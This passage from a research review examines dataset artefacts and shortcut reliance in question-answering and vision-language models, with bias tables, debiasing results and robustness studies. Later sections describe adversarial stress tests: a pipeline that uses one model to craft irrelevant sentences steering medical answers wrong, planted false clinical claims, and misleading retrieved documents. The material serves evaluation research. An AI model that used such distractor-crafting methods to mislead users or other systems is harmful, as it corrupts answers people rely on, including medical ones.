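Subtracting the bounds makes the measure conservative. Suppose a model answers 85% of one group correctly and 75% of the other. With samples of 800, the ranges are roughly 82.5% to 87.5% and 72% to 78%, so the prediction bias is about 4.5 points, compared with a raw gap of 10. If the raw gap were 5 points, the prediction bias would be 0.

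To allow for differences in difficulty, the human baseline measures the bias of one SQuAD annotator's answers against another's. For word distance, this human bias was 0.3 points, compared with 8.6 for BERT, so difficulty explains little of BERT's gap. For answer length, it was 13.6 points, more than BERT's 12.5, probably because people often disagree about where a long answer begins and ends. The human figures may be too low, because each is the smallest bias found between any two annotators.

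A model can also reduce its bias, measured as the gap in accuracy between the two groups, just by doing worse on the easier one. Shinoda and colleagues point out that models can reach human-level scores on examples a shortcut solves and still do badly on the others. Accuracy on each group therefore matters as well as the gap.

### Comparing pretrained models

The table gives prediction bias, in points, for five models fine-tuned on SQuAD, two instruction-tuned models and people. The last column shows average F1 on AdversarialQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

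| Model | Word distance | Keyword match | Entity type | Word overlap | Answer length | Average of seven shortcuts | Out-of-distribution F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 8.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 12.5 | 4.0 | 47.9 |
| ELECTRA | 8.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 10.3 | 3.4 | 52.5 |
| RoBERTa | 6.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 11.6 | 3.5 | 53.2 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 10.9 | 2.8 | 58.3 |
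| T5-Large | 4.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 12.5 | 3.0 | 61.3 |
| Flan-T5 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 13.6 | 2.3 | – |
| T0 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 16.7 | 5.1 | – |
| People | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 13.6 | 2.2 | – |

The other two shortcuts, the answer's position and whether it comes before or after the question's subject, never produced a bias above 1 point. Among the five fine-tuned models, those with better out-of-distribution scores generally had less bias, which is consistent with the breadth view.

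Flan-T5 came close to the human level, while T0 had a higher average bias than any model fine-tuned on SQuAD. T0 had less word-distance bias than the fine-tuned models, however. Training on many tasks therefore does not guarantee low bias. Of the two models, only Flan-T5 had trained on SQuAD, which may explain part of the difference, but they also differ in other ways.

Answer length accounts for most of the human average. The average over the other six shortcuts is 0.3 for people, 0.4 for Flan-T5, 1.4 for RoBERTa-Large, 2.6 for BERT and 3.1 for T0.

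### Debiasing one shortcut at a time

Mikula and colleagues then applied three debiasing methods to BERT, training a separate model for each of six shortcuts. Resampling repeats examples from the rarer group until both groups are equally common. Learned-mixin is Clark and colleagues' ensemble method. Confidence regularisation trains the model to reproduce an ordinary model's probabilities, but with less confidence on examples that are easy for a bias-only model.

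Each cell shows the remaining bias for the targeted shortcut, followed in brackets by the change in average F1 on the three out-of-distribution datasets.

| Targeted shortcut | Ordinary BERT | Resampling | Learned-mixin | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 12.5 | 6.9 (−2.7) | 0.9 (−8.0) | 11.2 (+2.4) |
| Word distance | 8.6 | 6.7 (+0.6) | 9.3 (−1.3) | 9.7 (+2.8) |
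| Keyword match | 2.6 | 2.0 (−0.4) | 0.0 (−5.0) | 2.4 (+2.7) |
| Entity type | 2.5 | 1.6 (+1.0) | 0.0 (−3.6) | 2.4 (+2.3) |
| Word overlap | 1.0 | 0.2 (+0.3) | 1.2 (−8.2) | 1.9 (+1.5) |
| Side of subject | 1.0 | 0.0 (−1.5) | 2.7 (−5.8) | 0.2 (+2.2) |
| Average | 4.7 | 2.9 (−0.5) | 2.3 (−5.3) | 4.6 (+2.3) |

When confidence regularisation targeted word distance, F1 rose by 2.8 points and the bias grew by 1.1. By contrast, the learned-mixin halved the average bias but lowered F1 by 5.3 points. Only resampling reduced all six biases, and it left average F1 almost unchanged.

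Confidence regularisation increased the word-distance bias, but it also raised accuracy on the harder questions from 70.7% to 71.6%. The gap widened because accuracy on the easier questions rose even more, so it does not show that the model handled counterexamples worse. With the learned-mixin, average accuracy on the harder groups fell from 75.1% to 71.6%, so its smaller gaps came partly from doing worse on easier questions. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of about 1 point are uncertain.

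Most of the change in F1 came from one dataset, Natural Questions. Without it, average F1 falls by about 1 point instead of 5.3 with the learned-mixin, and rises by about 0.6 points instead of 2.3 with confidence regularisation. The two measures therefore conflict much less on AdversarialQA and TriviaQA.

Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. When the learned-mixin targeted keyword match, it removed that bias completely but increased the bias for word distance by 2.2 points and for answer length by 3.0. A study that measured only the targeted shortcut would not detect these increases.

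### Training on adversarial questions

The best evidence that adversarial data collection reduces reliance on artefacts comes from AdversarialQA. Mikula and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large on different datasets and measured its bias on the same SQuAD questions. When trained on SQuAD, the model showed three biases above the human level. Training on AdversarialQA instead lowered all three: word distance from 4.8 to 1.7, keyword match from 2.4 to 1.9, and entity type from 0.9 to 0.

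Accuracy on the harder groups for these shortcuts also fell, by 2.3, 5.3 and 3.6 points, and the gaps shrank because accuracy on the easier groups fell further. The model trained on SQuAD had the advantage of being tested on its own dataset, so these drops do not show that adversarial questions are worse training data in general. Together with the losses that Kaushik and colleagues found on ordinary datasets, the results suggest that adversarial questions can reduce reliance on known shortcuts without improving accuracy.

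Training on ordinary datasets did not reliably remove SQuAD's biases. A model trained on Natural Questions had an entity-type bias of 5.4 points, six times that of the SQuAD model. Training on TriviaQA increased every bias the SQuAD model had, and answer-length bias reached 43.2 points.

### Which datasets reveal reliance?

Some datasets are much better guides to shortcut reliance than others. Štefánik and colleagues ranked ten models by exact match on each of six datasets, and also by their average rank for reliance on five shortcuts. They measured reliance as the percentage of accuracy a model loses on SQuAD questions that a shortcut cannot solve. All ten models were trained on SQuAD. Five were popular downloads, and the researchers trained the other five.

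They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. Without ties, this is

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relationship and −1 for opposite rankings. The third column gives the number of pairs without ties, calculated from the published ranks. The last column shows how much RoBERTa-Large relied on the shortcuts after training on each dataset.

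| Dataset | τ with reliance ranking | Pairs in the same order | Reliance after training on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 40 of 44 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 39 of 44 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 38 of 43 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 37 of 43 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 27 of 43 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 24 of 44 | 3.2% |

(The paper is inconsistent about two of these values. One of its tables gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA, but the published ranks give 0.81 and 0.76, as in its figure.)

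Scores on TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA all track reliance on artefacts well, which gives some support to out-of-distribution testing, but scores on the ordinary SQuAD test track it almost as well. With only ten models, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would often be about 0.25 away from 0, so the differences among the top four datasets mean little. Some of the agreement may also come from the measure itself, because a relative measure of reliance gives less accurate models worse scores.

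Scores on Natural Questions hardly track reliance on artefacts, yet they account for most of the F1 changes in the debiasing experiment. Štefánik and colleagues suspect the dataset's format is the cause, because its passages contain in-text references. SearchQA passages similarly contain markers between snippets. A score on either dataset may largely reflect how well a model handles the format.

A dataset that is good for testing may be bad for training. As a test set, TriviaQA tracked reliance on shortcuts best, but a model trained on it relied on shortcuts almost five times as much as the model trained on SQuAD.

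The choice of test matters most for the best models. NewsQA and Natural Questions both rank T5-Large first, but its average reliance on artefacts was 4.65%, which is 29% higher than the 3.61% for the least reliant model, a large version of ELECTRA. The paper reports this difference as 23%. The rankings also compare models that differ mostly in pretraining, so they can help someone choose a model, but they don't show that a remedy which raises one model's score has reduced its reliance.

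### High scores on VQA-CP from useless methods

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* uses deliberately crude methods to show that a method can exploit the reversal of answer frequencies between VQA-CP's training and test sets without getting better at answering questions.

One ignores the image and nearly all of the question. It counts the training answers for each of 65 question types, then picks an answer at random with a probability proportional to

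1 / number of times the answer occurs in training for that question type.

If 90% of the training answers to "Is there a" questions are "no" and 10% are "yes", one method answers "yes" 90% of the time. A second method uses the ordinary UpDown model but discards its top answer for every test question. A third pairs questions with random images during training and penalises the model for still giving the original answer.

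| Method | VQA-CP, yes/no | VQA-CP, number | VQA-CP, other | VQA-CP, all | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 64.7% |
| Inverted random answers | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 31.8% | 24.4% |
| UpDown, first choice rejected | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 30.9% |
| UpDown, random images | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 55.4% | 54.2% |

Random guessing beat every published method in the comparison on both yes/no and number questions. The highest published scores, from two versions of the learned-mixin, were 72.8% on yes/no questions and 31.1% on number questions. Rejecting UpDown's first choice nearly doubled its yes/no accuracy but halved its accuracy on held-out questions from the training distribution.

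The random-image method also gained mostly on yes/no and number questions. With a weaker penalty, it raised accuracy on other questions to 46.0%, while accuracy on held-out questions fell only to 59.3%. The small gain on other questions may be real, because guessing is unlikely to help when there are hundreds of possible answers.

In-distribution losses are easy to miss because researchers usually measure them by retraining the model on VQA v2. The training answers in VQA v2 are more balanced, so a method that inverts them has less effect. In the last row of the table, the random-image method lowered the score on held-out VQA-CP training questions by 10.5 points. When the model was retrained on VQA v2, the loss on that dataset was only 2.7 points. Comparisons that use retrained models may therefore understate the in-distribution losses of other debiasing methods.

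### Irrelevant image regions work as well as relevant ones

A remedy can also work for a reason other than the one its designers give. HINT and SCR train a model to base its answer on the parts of the image that people consider relevant, and both raise accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 points. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated the training with irrelevant and random regions to test whether the gains came from using the relevant ones.

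They also tried a penalty that uses no image regions:

total error = error against the correct answers + error against a score of 0 for every answer.

The second term penalises the model for being confident in any answer, right or wrong. The results in the table come from applying this term to a fixed 1% of the training set.

| Training method | VQA-CP v2 test | VQA-CP v2 training questions | VQA v2 |
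|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 40.1% | 84.0% | 64.4% |
| HINT, relevant regions | 48.2% | 73.9% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 71.2% | 60.3% |
| HINT, new random regions each epoch | 48.1% | 71.9% | 59.4% |
| SCR, relevant regions | 49.1% | 75.9% | 61.3% |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 49.2% | 75.7% | 59.1% |
| SCR, new random regions each epoch | 49.2% | 69.6% | 61.5% |
| Penalty without regions | 48.9% | 78.0% | 62.6% |

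On the VQA-CP test, the choice of regions made no significant difference. For each method, training with relevant regions and training with irrelevant or random ones also gave the same outcome, right or wrong, on about 90% of the questions.

Every version lowered accuracy on the training questions and on VQA v2. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by making the model forget the priors it learned in training, which helps when the test set reverses them.

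They also checked which part of the image most influenced each correct answer. That part was among the three most relevant regions for only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's. These shares were higher than with guidance from irrelevant or random regions, so the human guidance changed how the models used images but did not account for the gains in accuracy.

### What a sound evaluation would include

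A team that claims a new kind of augmentation makes a model rely less on word overlap should test the same trained model on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution questions. It should also choose the model's settings without looking at the final test set. For VQA-CP, *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* recommends holding out 8,000 training questions to measure in-distribution accuracy. It also recommends focusing on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers, and averaging several training runs when differences are small.

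The team should report accuracy separately for questions that word overlap can solve and questions it cannot, alongside human results. The strongest result would be a smaller gap between the two groups and higher accuracy on the second group. The team should also check whether reliance on other known shortcuts has increased.

The team could test its explanation with a control like Shrestha and colleagues', such as training another model on the same number of new examples with the word overlap left unchanged. If that model improved just as much, breaking the link between overlap and the answer would not explain the improvement.

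Finally, the team could use contrast sets, which test whether a model responds correctly to small changes that matter. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, define a contrast set around a test example x as a sample from

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

where x′ is an edited input, y′ is its correct answer, d measures how different the two inputs are, and ε is a small limit. In practice, experts decide what counts as a small edit. They usually change the answer but preserve as many of the original artefacts as possible.

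For example, an expert might change "shortest" to "longest" in a question. The new question shares almost all the same words with the passage and asks for the same type of answer, but its correct answer is different. A model that relies on word overlap and answer type is likely to repeat its old answer.

Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every example right, including the original. Gardner and colleagues tested strong models of the time on several question answering datasets and on NLVR2, where the model judges whether a sentence about two images is true. The scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES, and accuracy for NLVR2 and the remaining question answering dataset.

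| Dataset | Original test | Contrast examples | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| Quoref | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9% |
| ROPES | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6% |
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |
| NLVR2 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1% |

People's scores fell much less, from 95.2 to 88.4 on Quoref and from 76.0 to 73.0 on ROPES, so extra difficulty explains only part of the drop. Consistency is not comparable between datasets, because larger sets are harder to get completely right, and a BoolQ set has about five edited examples on average while a ROPES set has one.

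Contrast sets can also point to a particular shortcut. DROP's questions about the order of events usually mention the events in the same order as the passage. When Gardner and colleagues changed the order of events, for example by swapping their dates, the model scored 47.3 F1, compared with 67.5 on questions to which they had added a reasoning step.

A model can do well on contrast sets without having learned the task, because experts can write only some of the possible edits. The prediction bias measure has a similar limit, because Štefánik and colleagues could test only shortcuts that earlier work had identified.

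## Do large general-purpose models still rely on artefacts?

Irrelevant cues still make large general-purpose models miss questions they would otherwise answer correctly. A single irrelevant sentence can lower their scores on medical questions by 20 points or more, and a model shown a peacock with three legs may report two. It is harder to show that dataset artefacts cause these errors, because most developers do not publish their training data. Weak perception and over-reliance on the supplied text also explain some of them. Much of the evidence comes from open models with fewer than 40 billion parameters.

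### Effective robustness

In 2022, Awadalla and colleagues tested over 350 models, with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. Models that did better on SQuAD also did better elsewhere, and the relationship was close to a straight line on the logit scale, where

logit(s) = log[s / (1 − s)].

This scale stretches the ends, so a rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. They fitted the line to fully fine-tuned models and measured how far each model lay above it:

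logit(expected out-of-distribution F1) = a · logit(SQuAD F1) + b

effective robustness = actual out-of-distribution F1 − expected out-of-distribution F1.

Suppose a is 0.8 and b is −0.9 (invented values). A model that scores 90% on SQuAD should score 70.2% on the new datasets, and a model that scores 80% should score 55.2%. If the second model actually scores 62%, its effective robustness is 6.8 points, even though the first model is still more accurate there.

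Most modelling choices did not change how well a model performed out of distribution relative to its in-distribution performance. Three types of network architecture were equally robust after fine-tuning, and model size had no strong effect on robustness within the BERT and GPT-2 families. Methods that update only a few parameters made no noticeable difference, and neither did FreeLB and RXF, which train on perturbed inputs.

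Models used without fine-tuning lay well above the line. Some were zero-shot, given only the passage and question, while others used in-context learning, where the prompt also contains a few solved examples. The best in-context model did about as well on the 15 datasets as the best fine-tuned one, despite scoring more than 10 points lower on SQuAD. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned large GPT models on more SQuAD examples, from 16 up to 1,024, SQuAD scores rose and effective robustness fell. There were exceptions, such as SearchQA, where only the largest models kept an advantage without fine-tuning.

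The results for FreeLB and RXF fit the breadth view's prediction about targeted remedies. The study is less informative about pretraining data because the models differed in both architecture and pretraining text. The advantage of zero-shot models also depends partly on how "in-distribution" is defined. SQuAD is in-distribution for a model fine-tuned on it, but it is another unfamiliar dataset for a zero-shot model, so there is less reason to expect the zero-shot model's performance to drop on the other datasets.

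### When nobody outside the developer knows the training data

The same problem affects every test of a model whose training data are secret. A test question can match the training data in its exact wording, its source text, its format or the habits of the people who wrote it. A new SQuAD-style question cannot be in any existing model's training data, but it may come from the same distribution as thousands of questions that are. A biomedical question may look out-of-distribution but appear word for word in the pretraining text. Without access to the training data, researchers cannot tell whether p(x, y) has changed, or which part of it has.

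One way around this is to give a model two versions of the same question that differ in a single cue. The comparison works whether or not the question is out-of-distribution, but memorisation can still distort it, because a model that has memorised the answer may look robust to any change in the wording.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried to separate the two explanations, mostly in natural language inference. They deleted words from the sentences and measured how much of a model's accuracy survived:

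retention = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

For example, a drop from 90% to 70% on a task with three labels gives a retention of about 65%. When the nouns were removed, the systems that answered directly retained 36% to 72% on MNLI, an old and widely copied dataset, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool a model.

Contamination could explain this if the models had seen more of MNLI than of ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public pretraining text of an earlier version of OLMo, one of the models they tested. It contained about 72% of the source passages in two of ANLI's three rounds, but only 21% of MNLI's. They also compared robustness on items whose passages they had found with robustness on items whose passages they had not. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, and robustness was higher for the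 found items in some of these and lower in others. The search could detect only verbatim copies, so it would have missed a paraphrased test set.

Their stronger evidence comes from 368 new items based on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not under test wrote most of them. Some items imitated MNLI, where words such as "not" and "never" often mark contradictions, while others avoided the best-known cues of this kind. The table gives retention, in per cent, first with nouns removed and then with only nouns and verbs left, which removes the negation words.

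| Model | MNLI style, no nouns | Cue-free, no nouns | MNLI style, nouns and verbs only | Cue-free, nouns and verbs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
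| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

When words were deleted from the items, every model kept more of its accuracy on MNLI-style items if the negation words survived, and every model tested kept less if they did not. Memorisation cannot produce this pattern on new items, so the models can evidently use MNLI's artefacts. But they do not need them, since all eight models got 93% to 98% of the cue-free items right when nothing was deleted. The pattern is more reliable than the exact figures, because most items had only one human annotator and the MNLI-style and cue-free items also differed in length.

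A second experiment, on question answering, shows why hiding the passage no longer works as a simple check for artefacts. Six models answered 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ without the evidence passages and kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. A simple classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the most common answer. The wording of the questions therefore probably did not reveal the answers, and the models most likely relied on prior knowledge of biology.

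### Irrelevant sentences in medical questions

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, tested medical questions with an attack similar to Jia and Liang's. Their benchmark, MedDistractQA, adds irrelevant remarks to questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. The remarks use medical terms as jokes or metaphors, or attribute a medical detail to someone other than the patient. They lowered accuracy, and retrieving medical documents or fine-tuning on medical text did not fix the problem and sometimes made it worse.

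Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, built a harsher version, MedQA-TD. In one question, the correct answer is smudge cells, a finding in a blood sample. They added "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers", and Llama-3.1-8B switched to teardrop cells. They produced such sentences in three steps:

1. A large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, writes eight irrelevant sentences for each wrong option.
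2. The same model checks which options each sentence brings to mind. Sentences that suggest the correct option drop out.
3. It then answers the question with each remaining sentence added. Hong and colleagues keep the sentence that most favours a wrong option over the right one.

Two doctoral students in epidemiology reviewed 100 of the altered questions and judged that the alterations had not changed the correct answer to any of them. The table gives accuracy for six of the nine model configurations.

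| Model | Original questions | MedDistractQA | MedQA-TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7% | 54.5% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4% | 50.3% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 77.5% | 70.0% | 57.0% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 70.9% | 63.4% | 50.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, medical, reasoning first | 74.6% | 65.5% | 55.1% |
| MedGemma-27B, medical | 73.3% | 65.2% | 51.9% |

The MedDistractQA column better reflects ordinary use, because MedQA-TD keeps only the sentences that worked best on GPT-OSS-120B. Reasoning before answering reduced Qwen3-8B's loss on MedQA-TD from 29.7 points to 20.5, but it does not always prevent errors. In the parrot example, Llama's written reasoning described the parrot as a red herring, but the model still chose teardrop cells.

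The models make these errors because they follow the cue in the added sentence, not just because extra text confuses them. In a test of four models, average accuracy was about 65% on the original questions. It fell to 40.8% when an irrelevant sentence pointed to a wrong option and rose to 78.5% when the sentence pointed to the right one. One possible reason is that examination questions seldom contain useless details, so treating every detail as a clue usually works. The models would then be relying on an artefact of how people write examinations, but Hong and colleagues did not test this.

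Models are also easier to distract when their knowledge is weak. Among questions that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B originally got right, the distractor changed 57% to 78% of the answers when the model had only narrowly preferred the correct option, compared with 10% to 25% when it had preferred that option strongly. A model that knows more medicine should therefore be harder to distract, even if it is just as likely to treat irrelevant details as clues.

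Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information changed accuracy on MedQA-TD by at most half a point. Hong and colleagues' own method, EXCISE, blocks the model's attention to each sentence in turn and finds the one whose removal most weakens the model's current answer. That sentence may describe a vital symptom, so EXCISE leaves it out only if the model's internal representation of it is unusually different from that of the rest of the case. In three models, this raised accuracy on MedQA-TD by 16.7 to 22.8 points and lowered it on the original questions by 1.5 to 2.1. Without this comparison, accuracy on the original questions fell by 8 to 10 points.

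The method also improved results on MedDistractQA by 5.0 to 10.7 points, so its benefits extended beyond the distractors used to tune it. It needs access to the model's internals and a list of possible answers, so it cannot be used with hosted models or open-ended questions.

### Misleading documents and false claims

Retrieved documents can distract a model in the same way. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added to the prompt either a random document or one that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table gives scores on the three question answering datasets among their 11 tests, before and after they added the second kind of document.

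| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 → 64.0 | 84.0 → 33.0 | 87.3 → 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.4 → 41.4 | 70.0 → 63.3 | 80.0 → 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 → 37.6 | 77.0 → 72.4 | 85.0 → 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 54.4 → 41.5 | 65.0 → 28.0 | 75.0 → 22.2 |

Adding a random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by at most 3 points on these datasets, so most of the loss from distracting text came from its resemblance to the question, as it did for the much smaller models of 2017. The model that did best on the original questions was not the most resistant to distraction. Longer reasoning did not help either, since accuracy fell as the models used more reasoning tokens on the distracting prompts.

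Lee and colleagues then tried several remedies on Qwen3-4B, using separate training data with similar distractors. One form of reinforcement learning rewarded only correct final answers. Another also rewarded the model for picking out helpful information as it reasoned.

| Remedy | SealQA | MultihopRAG | Musique | Average of all 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 29.0 | 17.5 | 24.6 |
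| Instructions in the prompt | 30.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 25.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.1 | 26.0 | 16.2 | 16.7 |
| Reward for correct answers | 31.8 | 28.0 | 22.4 | 31.5 |
| Reward for answers and for finding the evidence | 36.7 | 32.0 | 20.5 | 33.4 |

The last method gained 8.8 points on the overall average, a harmonic mean that gives extra weight to low scores. It gained only about 3 points on average on the three question answering datasets, so most of the benefit came from other tasks, such as mathematics and tool use.

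False statements mislead models more than irrelevant ones do. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added a plausible but false medical claim to questions, supporting one wrong option. Average accuracy across 11 configurations of commercial and open models fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, dropped from 83.5% to 29.9%. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning started at 81.3% and changed 36.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 65.0% for Gemini. Claims attributed to an authority, such as a clinical guideline, were especially effective.

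This is weak evidence of reliance on artefacts. Reading comprehension datasets reward a model for answering from the passage, and Longpre and colleagues deliberately trained a reader model to do so. A model that accepts a false guideline is also answering from the text it was given, but in a setting where it should not. Some of the answers counted as errors may also be defensible, because a clinical panel judged that the original answer clearly remained correct in only 84.3% of the items it reviewed. When the prompt contained a claim for every option, including a true one for the correct option, average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no claims.

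Another response is to refuse to answer when the documents conflict. Won, An and Lee (2026), in *Sieve and Sage*, trained a small classifier to recognise sets of documents that mix good and misleading evidence, and to stop the language model from answering. The misleading documents in the training data all had a wrong answer substituted for the right one, but the tests also included negated statements and passages about a different subject. The system improved accuracy by up to 69.4 points over an ordinary model. This counts refusal as correct for a mixed set, even though one of the documents contains the answer, so it does not show that the model became better at finding the answer.

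### Shortcuts in reasoning traces

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before answering, and these steps can contain artefacts of their own. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, showed this with small six-layer networks trained to evaluate arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. For add(square(double(2)), 1), for example, a network computes 4, then 6 (the last digit of 16), then 7. One version had the whole trace as input at every step, while a "recursive" version had only the current subproblem and the answers returned to it.

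Yang and colleagues planted a cue in the training traces that always predicted the final answer, then broke the link at test time.

| Planted cue | Whole trace, training distribution | Whole trace, link broken | Whole trace, answers that followed the cue | Recursive version, link broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value returned by an earlier step | 100.0% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Hidden intermediate value | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
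| Odd or even position of the answer | 100.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

They also proved a result that helps explain this. The proof assumes that a learner chooses the shortest rule that fits its training data, and that some fitting rule that uses the whole trace is shorter than every one that uses only the subproblem. The learner will then get at least one familiar subproblem wrong when it appears without its usual surroundings. If the chosen rule gave the same answer whatever the surroundings, it would work on the subproblem alone, and the assumption excludes a rule that short from doing so.

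Hiding the rest of the trace removes the cue without anyone having to identify it, but someone still has to decide which parts each step needs. The cues in this experiment were also perfect predictors in training, which is rare in practice. The experiment shows that step-by-step reasoning alone does not prevent shortcuts, but it does not show how often large language models take them.

### Looking or guessing

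Removing the image is still the simplest check for reliance on artefacts in visual question answering. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, collected 540 images from existing benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro then generated four new questions for each image, three based on the original question or on simpler questions about the image, and one based on the image alone.

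| Model | Original question | Question written from the image alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 42.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 10.0% |

All 11 models did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Singla and colleagues take this as a sign that models answer from a question's wording and from general knowledge, but their own control makes that doubtful. Without the image, six small open models got only 5% to 9% of the original questions right, compared with 40% to 69% with it. Few of the correct answers can therefore have come from the text alone, unlike in VQA v2.

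The new questions may simply be harder. Another model rated them as more difficult, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers Gemini supplied. Removing the image also cannot detect rules that use both the image and the question, such as the one linking rackets to tennis.

Images that contradict expectations provide a more direct test. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, compared ordinary images with edited ones, such as a peacock with three legs or a diamond-shaped stop sign. A model that answers "two legs" might be following its expectation about peacocks or might be unable to count the legs. To find out which, they put solved examples in the prompt, half of them with edited images where possible. The examples should help a model that can count the legs but follows its expectation instead, and should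 do little for a model that cannot count them.

The table shows how 16 examples changed the accuracy of two open models, in points.

| Task | Qwen3-VL 32B, edited images | Qwen3-VL 32B, ordinary images | Qwen3-VL 235B, edited images | Qwen3-VL 235B, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour of an animal | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape of a road sign | +12.3 | 0.0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
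| Direction an object faces | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Position relative to another object | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |

Better familiarity with the answer format would have helped on both kinds of image, so most of the gain on edited images must have another source. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed in four of the five tasks, so the models had not simply learned to reject the usual answer, as some methods do on VQA-CP. This is less clear for leg counting, where both models lost 6 to 7 points on ordinary animals.

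Wang and colleagues then tested this explanation in another open model, Gemma-4 31B, by hiding the parts of its image representation that corresponded to the misleading expectation, such as "peacock". With no examples in the prompt, this raised the model's accuracy on leg counting from 40.9% to 58.8%. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen parts helped less, so the misleading cue was causing some of the errors.

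Weak perception explains other errors. Examples helped less when an animal had four or five legs, and they did not reliably help models count 8 to 16 simple shapes, where expectations about animals could not interfere. Smaller models also benefited less. An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL became 11.5 points less accurate at judging the direction of objects in edited images when it was given examples.

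The expectation that peacocks have two legs reflects the real world, as do the yellow bananas in VQA v2, so it is not strictly an artefact. It is useful for nearly every real photograph, but it is hard to get a model to drop it when the image shows otherwise.

### Do the gains from new training reach new images?

In-context examples leave the model unchanged and take up space in every prompt. Singla and colleagues tried to make a lasting change by training Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning on 440 of their images. The model generated several answers to each question, and training made the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and in the right format. They trained a separate version on each of the four kinds of rewritten question and kept the part of the model that processes images fixed.

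On held-out questions of the same kind, accuracy rose by 17.1 to 26.7 points. All four versions were also tested on questions from benchmarks not used to build the training set, plus some items designed to expose language priors. Accuracy there rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%, so the gains extended to new images.

The evidence that the model relied less on text is weaker. Singla and colleagues measured only accuracy and did not repeat the test without images after training. Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format. They also did not train a version on the original questions, so the rewritten wording may not have been necessary. The version that transferred best was trained on questions adapted from the original ones, not on those written from the image alone. One would expect the opposite if the training helped because it required the model to look at the image.
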